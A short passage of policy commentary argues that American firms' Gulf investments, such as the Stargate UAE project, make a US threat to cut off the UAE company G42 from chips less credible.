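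American companies also depend on the Gulf. OpenAI and Oracle are partners in Stargate UAE, a $30 billion project, and American AI companies want Gulf investment. If the United States cut off G42 for serving the wrong customers, it would hurt some of its own largest companies. The more those companies build in the Gulf, the less believable a threat to cut off G42 becomes, even if no other country's chips improve.
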